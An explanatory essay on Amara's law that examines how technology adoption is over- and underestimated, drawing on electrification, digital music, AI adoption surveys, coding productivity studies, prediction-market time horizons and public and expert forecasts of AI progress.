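In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a 2026 column for the engineering magazine IEEE Micro, the economist Shane Greenstein attributes the two halves of the law to different processes. Early on, friction slows a technology down. An invention leaves a laboratory where everyone agrees on the problem and enters organisations whose departments have their own budgets and targets. Buyers have to get it through purchasing rules and compatibility checks, train staff, and persuade people who are used to working another way.

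Inventors often discover these obstacles only by trying the product on customers. VideaHealth makes software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists liked the help, but they bought the software for its coloured overlay on the X-ray, which they could show to patients. Many patients were being diagnosed but leaving without treatment, and the picture helped persuade them to have the cavity filled.

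Later, changes accumulate in ways that no single planner foresees. Greenstein's example is the internet after 1995. Hundreds of thousands of firms and users experimented at the same time, copied what worked and dropped what didn't. Broadband and 4G made new kinds of business possible, and laws and users' expectations changed too. Nobody in 1995 could have designed the commercial internet of 2025, because the necessary knowledge did not exist in any one place.

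Digital music went through both processes. The MP3 format solved the engineering problem by making music files small enough to send over networks. Napster, an early file-sharing service, then showed that people wanted music this way, but there were no suitable licences or payment systems, and record companies had little reason to cooperate. Apple built the iPod and iTunes on AAC, a newer format with a simpler arrangement for collecting and distributing patent royalties, and many people who wanted to pay for music finally could. At the height of the legal battles, with the industry's revenues falling, an observer could reasonably have concluded that people had exaggerated the effect of digital music. Over the next two decades, streaming services combined licensing, subscriptions and smartphones, and changed how people make, find and pay for music.

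A forecaster in the Napster years could have understood audio compression perfectly and still missed all this, because the outcome depended on phones and contracts that did not exist yet. This explains why people misjudge long-run effects, but not fully why they underestimate them, since later inventions can also replace a technology. Greenstein praises Microsoft for understanding the customers of Encarta, its encyclopedia on disc, but the company closed it in 2009 after free online encyclopedias had taken its readers. Greenstein thinks nobody can forecast the long-run effects of language models. If he is right, an estimate made today could be too high or too low.

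### A worked example

The pattern in Amara's law can arise simply because adoption follows a curve and people expect a straight line. Suppose the share of firms using a new technology follows a logistic curve, the S-shape that students of diffusion often use:

A(t) = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.4 × (t − 15)))

A is the percentage of firms using the technology t years after its launch, 15 is the year when half of them use it, and 0.4 is the rate of spread. While users are few, their number grows by about 49% a year, because each new user gives other firms something to copy. Growth slows once most firms have the technology. Suppose people expect adoption to rise by a steady 3 percentage points a year. These figures are all invented.

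| Years after launch | Expected adoption | Actual adoption | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 2% | 13 too high |
| 10 | 30% | 12% | 18 too high |
| 15 | 45% | 50% | 5 too low |
| 20 | 60% | 88% | 28 too low |

The education ministry could easily make a serious mistake by cancelling the new courses in year 10, when a review would find 12% of firms using the technology instead of the promised 30%. The courses need six years to produce their first graduates, and by year 16, 60% of firms use the technology.

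The pattern disappears with other choices of the two curves. If people expect adoption to rise 6 points a year, they are too optimistic at every date until everyone has adopted. If they expect 3 points a year but the midpoint comes in year 8, adoption is ahead of expectations from the start, so people never overestimate it. If the technology only ever suits a tenth of firms, adoption never catches up with expectations.

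Ridley guesses that people expect too much of a technology for about a decade, get it roughly right at year 15 and expect too little by year 20. Expectation and reality also meet at about year 14 in the example, but only because of the numbers in it. Ridley's own cases don't fit the 15-year figure well. He says the novelist William Gibson's 1984 idea of "cyberspace" looked overrated 15 years later, when the dotcom bubble burst. He also says that engineers had perfected light bulbs, dynamos and electric motors by 1885, yet electricity began to transform factories only in the early decades of the twentieth century.

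Ridley also quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 the internet's economic effect would prove "no greater than the fax machine's". Ridley attributes this underestimate, made only seven years ahead, to people becoming pessimistic when the first excitement fades. That is plausible, but a law that allows both overestimates and underestimates within ten years is hard to disprove.

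### Testing the law

Accounts of Amara's law tend to leave out failed technologies. In 2001, according to Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* (2026), business people were excited about a secret invention codenamed "Ginger", which Steve Jobs said would be "as big a deal as the PC". It was the Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter, and those expectations are still too high a quarter of a century later.

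A fair test needs a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed. The research firm Gartner has published something close to this each year since 1995, marking where it thinks various new technologies are on its "hype cycle". This curve rises to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs slowly towards ordinary use. David Gerard objects that no empirical study supports the curve and that it leaves out technologies that never follow it. He says people promoting a failed technology like the curve because it implies that success is inevitable.

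The investor Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of Gartner's hype cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). Of the technologies on the 1995 chart, object-oriented programming became so common that nobody remarks on it, and "emergent computing" disappeared. Speech recognition, which seemed almost ready, took decades longer. Mullany also concluded that the charts had missed most of the important technologies adopted since 2000 when those technologies were new. In those cases, Gartner's analysts underestimated the technology early on.

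In August 2024, The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's count and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Of those that disappoint, six in ten never recover. Cloud computing and solar power spread without a bust, while enthusiasm for home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes faded and has not returned. The count relies on Gartner's opinion of where each technology stood, and one academic The Economist consulted called the data "vibe-based". It also measures enthusiasm, so it can't show whether cloud computing eventually changed more than people had expected. But it does show that early disappointment is a poor reason to expect later success.

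The best-documented case for the law is electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why productivity was growing so slowly amid many inventions in microelectronics, and compared computers with electric power. According to Buteau's summary of David's figures in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. Their share took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to reach 50%. David blamed the delay largely on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" built around steam or water power, as quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*.

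The productivity gains from electrification were large when they came. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, Paul David and Gavin Wright describe how American manufacturing productivity growth accelerated sharply after the First World War. They attribute this to a new kind of factory designed around electric power, which saved on buildings and equipment and let each worker produce more. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing in the 1920s.

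This history shows that a technology's effects can arrive decades after the technology. David and Wright measured what happened, not what people had predicted, so their work isn't evidence that people expected the effects too soon or underestimated their size. Electricity is also a famous success, so using it as evidence raises the same selection problem as the anecdotes.

Researchers who compare dated forecasts with results have not found clear support for the law's second half. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports that Fye and colleagues scored 38–39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead as successful, and only 14% of longer ones. These rates don't show whether forecasts with the wrong date were too early or too late. Farmer and Lafond measured the direction of error in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) by extending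 past trends and checking them against later data. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend predicted, which is the opposite of a long-run underestimate. However, they studied improvement in the technologies themselves, while Amara was talking about their effects.

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list comes closer to a real test of Amara's law because they chose the innovations in advance. Fewer than half came true by 2000, so they overestimated progress even 33 years ahead. But the list contains only what they thought of, and the long run may surprise people mainly through effects nobody listed. That possibility makes the law's claim that people underestimate long-run effects very hard to test.

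### How fast American firms have taken up AI

Forecasters in 2022 badly underestimated how well AI would do on tests over the next three years. Companies have adopted AI more slowly than its test scores have improved. The best record of its spread comes from the U.S. Census Bureau, which asks a national sample of firms about AI every two weeks.

| Period | US firms using AI | What the Census Bureau asked about |
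|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 5.1% | Producing goods or services |
| June 2025 | about 9% | Producing goods or services |
| December 2025 to early May 2026 | 17–20% | Any business function |
| Second quarter of 2026 | just over 21% | Any business function |

The Economist reported the 2024 figure, and the Federal Reserve (2026) reported the one for June 2025. The range for the following winter and spring comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Part of the jump between June and December 2025 came from a change in the wording of the survey question. The Census Bureau had asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, but in November it began asking about any business function, so a firm that used AI only for marketing could now count.

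*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, under the old wording, AI use grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. On a logistic curve, that is a rate of a little over 0.5 a year. Electricity's share of power in American factories rose from 5% in 1899 to half in the early 1920s, a rate of about 0.13. By this rough comparison, AI is spreading about four times as fast. This overstates AI's relative speed, because a firm counts as a user if it uses AI in one function, while a factory owner had to replace the machinery that drove the plant.

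The figure also depends on who is counted. About 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but they employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. In late 2025, The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* reported that many company bosses were losing patience with slow results, while ChatGPT's weekly users had doubled since February to about 800 million.

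American firms at first overestimated their own use of AI, according to TechInformed's account of a July 2026 working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. The paper compared what firms expected with what they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025 they no longer overestimated it, as just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months and just over 21% were. The forecasts covered only six months and only whether a firm used AI at all, so they are weak evidence of its effects. But they suggest that firms stopped overestimating within about two years, much sooner than Ridley's 15.

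Outside observers had a harder time forecasting. The Economist's August 2024 article noted that the share of firms using AI had slipped from 5.4% earlier that year, and that roughly the same share planned to use it in the coming months. According to the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, the share of firms expecting to use AI began to rise that same month, and actual use followed about six months later. At least one short-run forecast was much too low, with a median estimate of the leading AI companies' 2025 revenue that was about half the actual figure. So the first half of Amara's law fits how companies planned for AI in 2023, but not the following two years as well.

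### From more code to more software

Programmers adopted AI early, so their work gives an early indication of how much of AI's gains reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the current year were using AI privately. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that write code alongside the programmer; and agents that work alone on a task.

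Autocomplete raised commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40%, and adding both kinds of agent brought the total gain to 180%. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases (finished versions that people can install) by 30%. Agents that worked alongside programmers had the most uneven effect, raising lines of code by 741%, pull requests (changes submitted for a colleague to review) by 65%, and releases by 20%.

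Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still have to do. Someone must review the code and decide whether to ship it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose AI-written code (C) and human review (H) count equally, an assumption made here for simplicity. Output is then

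Y = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

In a model where output depends on code and review, starting at equal levels, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%. More code adds almost nothing beyond that, because review becomes the limit. Doubling both code and review doubles output. Firms therefore gain far more once they reorganise the slow steps, as factory owners did when they stopped fitting electric motors into buildings designed for steam.

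New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and risen more mildly on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months has so far not increased in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them. Their data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where gains may be larger. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), an earlier study with a different method, found an even smaller gain. According to its dataset, AI writes an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States and has raised programmers' quarterly output of code by 3.6%.

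### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Earlier technologies did nothing to help people adopt them, but Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks AI could. In *My AI Opinions*, he defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. He starts from the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years to go from invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that time because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' revenue did at the same stage.

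He argues for a shorter gap because companies adopting computers had to hire IT staff and security experts and buy specialist software, while sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself and plan employee training. A firm could sign a contract one day and have the AI start connecting itself to the firm's systems the next.

In the worked example, this would mean that the rate of spread rises partway along the curve. If it doubled to 0.8 in year 10, when 12% of firms use the technology, half of firms would have it by the middle of year 13 and 88% by year 15, five years sooner than at the original rate. People who expected the slow pace of the first ten years to continue would be badly wrong.

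Alexander's main counter-argument is regulation, which he calls very strong. It accounts for much of the probability he gives to a gap longer than three years and almost all of what he gives to one longer than ten. He still expects it to give way eventually. He says that regulation delayed Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years, and that AI needs no government approval for some jobs. Success in those jobs would be evidence that it is safe to allow in others. People who expect slower diffusion give the obstacles more weight, as "AI as Normal Technology" does.

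Alexander's argument deals best with technical friction, such as installing software and training staff. It deals less well with cases like digital music, which record companies held up because they did not want to license their songs. Demand may be another limit, judging by the app figures, since AI can write an app without giving anyone a reason to use it. However, Demirer and colleagues studied tools far weaker than the AI Alexander has in mind, and each new generation raised releases a little more than the one before.

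If Alexander is right about regulation, the education ministry should expect AI to change different trades at different times. A small firm can hand its bookkeeping to AI without asking a regulator, while electrical work usually has to meet safety codes and pass inspections. The ministry would therefore have less time to rebuild the bookkeeping course than the electricians' course, even if AI became equally good at both jobs in the same year.

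## Which time horizons forecasters and futurists work on

Many of the questions forecasters answer are settled within days or months, while futurists typically look ten or more years ahead. Much of this difference comes from what each group is paid and respected for.

### What people bet on

The largest count of forecasting questions covers the prediction market Polymarket. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, collected 802,863 settled contracts that Polymarket had listed since January 2023. Of these, 74.3% dated from 2026, when Polymarket was moving towards contracts that repeat throughout the day, such as bets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise over the next fifteen minutes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) dates the first fifteen-minute and four-hour versions to October 2025, and Polymarket later added a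 five-minute version.

One coin can produce 96 fifteen-minute contracts a day, so counting contracts exaggerates how much people care about the next fifteen minutes. Half of the contracts attracted less than $3,542 each, while the top 1% accounted for 62.4% of all trading. In a simple model by Mahrous and Di Pietro, a contract scheduled to run twice as long had about 1.5 times the total trading volume, but about a quarter less per day.

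Their count includes only contracts that have settled, so it can't show how much money goes into distant questions. It leaves out a contract listed in 2023 about an event in 2033, for example, no matter how much people have bet on it.

In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) counted 64.7 million trades on the prediction market Kalshi up to the end of 2025, of which 66.7% were on sports. To study how prices change as an event approaches, Le sorted trades into nine bands by the time left. Six bands cover the last 48 hours, and one covers everything more than a month away.

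AI questions are hard to pick out in these figures because Le put 42.5% of Polymarket's contracts in a category called "Other", which mixes technology launches with celebrity news and internet jokes. Contracts such as Kalshi's on the year-end LiveBench leader are examples of the AI questions that attract traders, but they don't show what share of AI betting such questions make up.

Metaculus, a forecasting site where people earn points instead of money, keeps some AI questions open for decades. Counting its questions by closing date would be a poor measure of effort, because a forecaster can spend a minute on one question and a week on another. There is no count of the hours forecasters spend on questions about next quarter compared with questions about the 2040s.

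### Five to fifty years

The futurist Sohail Inayatullah puts the time horizon of futures studies at five to fifty years in *Futures Studies Theories and Methods* (2013), compared with one to five years for ordinary planning. He also thinks that planners aim to settle on one future, while futurists aim to open up several.

The University of Turku's *Time and Possibility* gives the same range, citing a 2012 review by Nordlund, and explains it using a 2005 survey by Brier (not the Brier of the Brier score). Futurists avoid the next few years because too little can change in that time to produce real alternatives, and because they want to distinguish themselves from media commentators, who already cover the near future. Beyond fifty years, clients have no use for the work, audiences can't relate to it, and the results start to sound like science fiction.

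In practice, many studies stay in the nearer part of the range. Bauer (2018), in *When is the future?*, examined 25 official exercises in Austria, including foresight studies and assessments of new technologies. Most looked about 10 to 20 years ahead, and none went beyond 50. She also found a general tendency to shorten the horizon, which she thought defeated the purpose of the exercises. KnowledgeWorks, an American education organisation, typically uses ten years, according to Swanson (2019), in *When You Think About the Future, What's Your Time Horizon?*

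A ten-year horizon would suit the education ministry. If its new courses take six years to produce their first graduates, a ten-year study would cover the first four years of those graduates' careers. But without probabilities, officials couldn't use the study to judge whether the courses are worth their cost.

### Why forecasting platforms favour near questions

Forecasters learn from results, and a ten-year question takes ten years to give one. Showing that someone forecasts well also takes many results. Suppose one forecaster's average Brier score is 0.15 and another's is 0.20, and the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.2. By the usual statistical standard, it would take about 64 questions to be fairly confident that the first is better. If one question closed each week, that would take a little over a year. They could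 answer 64 ten-year questions today, but nobody could compare their results until the late 2030s, which is longer than an employer looking for a good forecaster will wait.

Near questions are also easier to settle. Mahrous and Di Pietro found that contracts naming an explicit source for the result had roughly six to nine times the trading volume of those that didn't, after controlling for other basic features. Contracts without an identifiable source had about five times the odds of a formal dispute as those settled by an automatic feed, such as a price. These are associations, and popular subjects may have better sources. Still, a question settled by an automatically updated leaderboard suits a platform far better than one that someone will have to judge in 2036.

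Mahrous and Di Pietro cite evidence that some traders manipulated the settlement of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, and that the fifteen-minute contracts did not have this problem.

### What a ten-year contract is worth

Betting on a distant event also ties up money. The buyer of a prediction-market contract pays now, but any dollar she wins arrives only when the question is settled. Suppose she could earn 4% a year safely elsewhere. A dollar that is certain to arrive in ten years is worth

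1 / 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 0.68

to her today. If she gives the event an 80% chance, the contract is worth 0.80 × 0.68 ≈ 0.54. Anyone who read a price of 54 cents as a probability would think the event about as likely as a coin toss, when the buyer thinks it very likely.

She may not find anyone to trade with. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the buyers of "yes" and "no" together put up the dollar that one of them will receive. Let d be today's value of a certain dollar at the closing date, p the probability the "yes" buyer gives the event, and q the probability the "no" buyer gives it. The most they will pay is dp and d(1 − q), so they can trade only if

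dp + d(1 − q) ≥ 1, or p − q ≥ 1/d − 1

At ten years, 1/d − 1 is 0.48, so two people's estimates must be at least 48 percentage points apart for them to trade. Someone who gives the event an 80% chance can trade only with someone who gives it 32% or less.

| Time until the contract pays | Value today of a certain dollar | Most that someone who gives it 80% would pay | Smallest disagreement that allows a trade |
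|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0.99 | $0.79 | 1 percentage point |
| 1 year | $0.96 | $0.77 | 4 points |
| 5 years | $0.82 | $0.66 | 22 points |
| 10 years | $0.68 | $0.54 | 48 points |
| 15 years | $0.56 | $0.44 | 80 points |

A four-month bet on a leaderboard attracts anyone whose opinion differs slightly from the market's, while a fifteen-year bet on bookkeeping attracts only people who are nearly certain, on both sides. The table's figures apply to traders who care only about expected profit and hold their contracts to the end, but some traders bet for fun and others hope to sell within months.

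The effect shows up in real prices. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that for months in 2025, traders on Polymarket could buy "no" for about 96 cents on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Read as a probability, the price implied a 4% chance of his return. Buyers would earn 4.2% for locking up their money for most of the year, roughly what a safe investment would have paid.

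Le found that prediction-market prices are too close to 50% more than a month before a contract ends. Using his average for all subjects, and ignoring any general lean towards "yes" or "no", a contract priced at 70 cents in its last hour has about a 70% chance of paying out, while one priced at 70 cents more than a month ahead has about a 75% chance. One possible cause is the cost of waiting for the payout. Another is bettors' long-known tendency to overpay for long shots.

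Gebele and Matthes tried to separate the cost of waiting for a contract to settle from errors of judgement. They took contracts on which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for a week, used the highest prices at each length of time before settlement to estimate what traders charge for waiting, and adjusted the other prices accordingly. Before the adjustment, near-certain contracts looked more underpriced the further they were from settlement. The adjustment removed between 48% and 88% of that pattern.

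The correction did much less for overall accuracy. The average Brier score in the sample was 0.032 for prices within 30 days of settlement and 0.107 for prices more than 180 days away, and the correction improved the second figure only to 0.106. Paying traders to wait can't close most of this gap, because it exists mostly because distant events are harder to predict.

### Paying people to wait

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket introduced a 4% reward on selected long-running contracts in September 2025. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) notes that nobody can yet measure the effect of these payments on real long-range prices, because too few long contracts have started and finished under the new rules. He therefore tested the idea in 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders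 played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Each AI trader had $10,000 and some private evidence about an event whose true probability was either 5% or 95%. Half of the markets settled in four days and the other half in two years, and half of each group paid interest on contracts. The traders had equally good evidence in every market, so any loss of accuracy in the two-year markets came from the delay.

The delay cut the share of traders' wealth held in the market from 75% to 17%, and paying interest brought it back up to 62%. Interest also removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy, though that loss was small. Without interest, two years of waiting moved prices only 0.72 percentage points further from the truth, compared with the roughly 6 points an economic model predicted. An earlier study of real bets on Intrade, a now-closed exchange, found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets more than 100 days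 from the end.

Interest may do more to get people to take part than to correct prices. The simulation may also overstate the benefit of interest. Maresca dropped the cautious AI traders after trial runs because they rarely bet, and real people are less consistent than language models. Two years is also much shorter than ten. Someone who would otherwise buy shares expects to earn more than 4% a year, and that gap grows with every year of waiting.

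Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi, which pays interest more widely, than on Polymarket. The exchanges differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that interest explains the gap. Gebele and Matthes also warn that Polymarket's reward could backfire, because traders can collect it at almost no risk by holding both "yes" and "no" on the same question, and may then demand a higher return on every other contract.

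Polymarket also has a way of returning some of the money early, which works for questions with several candidates. Suppose eight companies compete to be first with a new product, and a trader holds "no" on seven of them. At most one of those seven contracts can lose, so she is sure of at least $6. Polymarket lets her convert the seven contracts into $6 and a "yes" on the eighth company, so that she has to wait only for the last dollar. If the seven have almost no chance, Gebele and Matthes's formula puts the average price of "no" at

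1 − (1 − d)/7

With d at 0.68, that is about 95 cents, compared with 68 cents for an equally certain ordinary contract. Their data fit the formula, since contracts on questions with more candidates did trade closer to a dollar. This helps with a question about which company will win a race, but the ministry wants to know whether the change will happen at all, and that question has only two answers, "yes" and "no".

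### Scoring forecasts without waiting for the answer

A tournament organiser can score forecasts without waiting for the outcome by asking each forecaster to predict the median answer of a separate group working on the same question. The score is the squared difference between her prediction and that median. If she believes the other group is careful and well informed, her best guess at its median is her own careful estimate of the outcome. She gets her score within weeks, even on a question about 2100.

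The weakness of scoring forecasters against the crowd's median is that the whole crowd can be wrong. In 2022, for example, superforecasters gave a median probability of only 2.3% to AI achieving a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it later did. Suppose one forecaster had said 20% and another 2%. Against the median, the first would have had an error of 0.031 and the second almost none. Against the actual outcome, their errors would have been 0.64 and 0.96. Scoring against the median would therefore have given a forecaster who saw the change coming a reason to keep quiet, which is a serious drawback for a technology that surprises most experts.

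Another approach is to replace the distant question with nearer ones whose answers would change the estimate. Suppose ministry officials think there is a 30% chance that software will do most bookkeeping without human checking by 2041. They ask whether, by 2028, a large accounting-software company will accept legal liability for accounts prepared by its AI. If one does, they will raise their estimate to 60%, and if none does, they will lower it to 15%. These figures are consistent only if the officials give the 2028 event a one in three chance, because ⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 15% = 30%.

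The officials can calculate in advance how much the answer to the 2028 question would improve their 2041 forecast. Their current forecast of 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The 2028 answer will move that forecast to either 60% or 15%, with expected scores of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.13. Weighted by the chance of each, these average 0.165, about a fifth lower than before. Learning which company leads a leaderboard in December would lower the expected score by almost nothing.

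All these numbers are invented, and in a real case the 60% and 15% would be opinions that nobody could check before 2041. A forecaster might be excellent at predicting what software companies will do by 2028 but wrong about what that means for bookkeepers. But writing the estimates down would at least let colleagues see which assumption to argue about.

### Why futurists can stay vague

Futurists rarely face any of these tests, because most clients buy ideas about the future and don't check them ten years later. Whatley and Agar (2025) argue that this gives consultants a reason to sound certain and avoid dates. Their example is a 2022 report by the Future Today Institute, a consultancy, which predicted that "synthetic biology will make aging a treatable pathology" without saying when. When they asked for the firm's earlier publications, a spokesperson said it no longer kept past reports available.

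One firm's reply is weak evidence about a whole profession, and Whatley and Agar wrote an opinion essay, not a survey. They also count technology executives such as Elon Musk as futurists, and Musk does give dates. He moved his target for a mission to Mars from 2022 to 2024, then 2026, then 2028. Critics can use those dates to show that he was wrong, which they can't do with a consultant who never gives any.

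Many futurists would say they don't make predictions. Inayatullah lists prediction as only one of four approaches, alongside comparing people's images of the future, asking who benefits from them, and working out futures together with those affected. Jane McGonigal of the Institute for the Future says the point of looking ten years ahead is to see how much could change. By that standard, a study succeeds if its readers notice a risk they had ignored, regardless of its Brier score.

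That is a fair defence, but it gives clients no obvious way to tell good work from bad. Whatley and Agar add that vivid detail makes an event seem more likely than it is, a psychological finding that McGonigal herself acknowledges. So a client could leave a workshop more prepared but less well calibrated. Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller, who work on the quality of futures research, criticise studies that list recent facts in favour of one future and leave out similar facts pointing elsewhere, a fault clients can check for as soon as they receive a report.

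### What experts write when asked about the long run

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center regularly asks large numbers of experts to write about the future of digital technology. In one survey, hundreds of them wrote about human resilience as AI takes on a larger role in work and daily life. The center asked which "cognitive, emotional, social and ethical capacities" people should cultivate and what they should do now. It did not ask for probabilities or dates, and the answers in *Closing Thoughts*, the last chapter of the report, contain few of either.

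Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre on data ethics at Marquette University, comes closest to making a forecast. He doesn't expect AI to take on a dramatically larger role in the next decade or two, because he thinks costs, cautious institutions and public distrust will slow its adoption. To test this prediction, a forecaster would need to know what counts as dramatic. Ari Wallach, the founder of Longpath Labs, compares AI with the printing press and industrialisation, and asks people to consider its effects on those not yet born.

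Zimmer and Wallach give similar advice despite their opposite expectations. Zimmer wants schools to teach ethics, civic reasoning and a critical understanding of digital tools, while Wallach wants them to teach critical thinking, judgement and lifelong learning. A ministry that doesn't know whose expectations are right can use advice that fits both, but this advice is very general, and neither essay would help officials decide how many bookkeepers to train.

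## How far ahead the public and governments look

Futurists and experts on AI often write for readers who are willing to think at least ten years ahead. Surveys suggest that most people rarely think that far ahead, but the best-known figures come from samples that aren't nationally representative.

### What "the future" means to people

In *Cognitive representations of the future* (2006), Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad asked 572 people from 24 countries how many years ahead the word "future" brought to mind. The average answer was 15 years and the median was 10. They also asked how often people thought about their own lives at seven distances into the future, from one day to more than twenty years.

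*Thinking About the Future* (Tonn and Conrad, 2007), a second paper on the same survey, found that respondents thought less often about each more distant period. They could clearly picture the next two to five years, but the picture faded at around ten to twenty. They still wanted humanity to plan actively for most periods out to more than a century ahead, so people may support preparing for a time they can't picture clearly.

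Tonn and Conrad sent the survey to their own email contacts and mailing lists in early 2004 and asked people to pass it on. Three-quarters of those who answered were American, and 45% had a graduate degree. The researchers warned that such a sample can't show how any population thinks.

The Institute for the Future's press release *Survey Finds Majority of Americans Don't Think about the Future* (2017) reported that 53% of Americans rarely or never think about something that might happen, or that they might do, at least 30 years ahead, while 60% think about the next month every day. It also stated that more than a third never think ten years ahead, but that figure combines the 17% who never do with another 19% who do so less than once a year, according to the survey's author, Jane McGonigal, in Slate's *Our Puny Human Brains Are Terrible at Thinking About the Future* (2017).

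McGonigal gave a margin of error of two percentage points, which is about right for a random sample of 2,818 adults. But the institute recruited its participants through Facebook and Twitter, and the margin doesn't account for how people who choose to take a survey about the future might differ from other adults.

Later that year, the polling company Ipsos put almost the same question to 1,004 American adults and weighted the answers to match the population. Ipsos' *Plurality of Americans Are Unsure of How the Company They Work For* (2017) found even less long-range thinking:

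| How often people think ahead | Institute for the Future | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years ahead: rarely or never | 36% | 40% |
| At least 10 years ahead: weekly or more | 29% | 22% |
| At least 30 years ahead: rarely or never | 53% | 71% |
| At least 30 years ahead: weekly or more | 17% | 11% |

The Ipsos figures are probably more accurate, though Ipsos also used an online panel and didn't define "rarely". When Ipsos asked how far ahead people typically think about their own future, 46% chose five years or less and 25% chose more than ten. Only 18% usually looked more than ten years ahead when thinking about their working life. A student choosing a bookkeeping course will probably have to work in the field for much longer than ten years.

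### What people expect from AI soon and over decades

Pollsters who ask about AI usually specify a single time horizon, which varies between organizations. Ipsos has asked whether AI will change daily life in the next three to five years, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asks about AI's effect on the United States over ten years, and the Pew Research Center asks about twenty.

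Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but few workers expect to lose their own soon. In June 2026, 71% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that AI would mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. In a Gallup poll of workers, 18% thought their current job was very or somewhat likely to disappear within five years because of new technology, up from 15% in 2025 (reported in Fortune, 2026).

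The Pew and Gallup polls don't by themselves show that people see AI as a distant threat, because their questions differ in subject as well as time span. Pew asked about the whole country, and Gallup asked workers about their own jobs. A worker could reasonably expect many jobs to go within five years without expecting to lose her own. A third poll, by Gallup and Bentley University, suggests that the time span matters less than it seems. Semafor reports that nearly eight in ten adults in that poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, at least as many as expected it over Pew's two decades.

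The Future of Life Institute (2025) found in a poll that the American public expects superhuman AI much later than AI that matches human experts, and that few people think expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it has a stake in public opinion on this subject, but its result fits the common view that large technological changes come slowly.

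### Public, expert and superforecaster expectations

The Forecasting Research Institute compares the public with specialists by putting the same questions to each group. Its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered a new set between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question used a benchmark from METR, a research organisation that measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can finish. The length of a task is the time it would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these median answers:

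| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year AI completes 8-hour tasks 80% of the time | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

The groups nearly agreed on the length of task AI could complete by the end of the year, but disagreed by up to nine years on when it would reach 8 hours. When the survey opened, the best AI systems could complete tasks of 1.5 hours, and all three groups expected that length to at least double in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes only about 1.4 more doublings (log₂(8/3)), yet the public's median puts that more than ten years later. The superforecasters' answers imply 1.2 doublings in one to two years.

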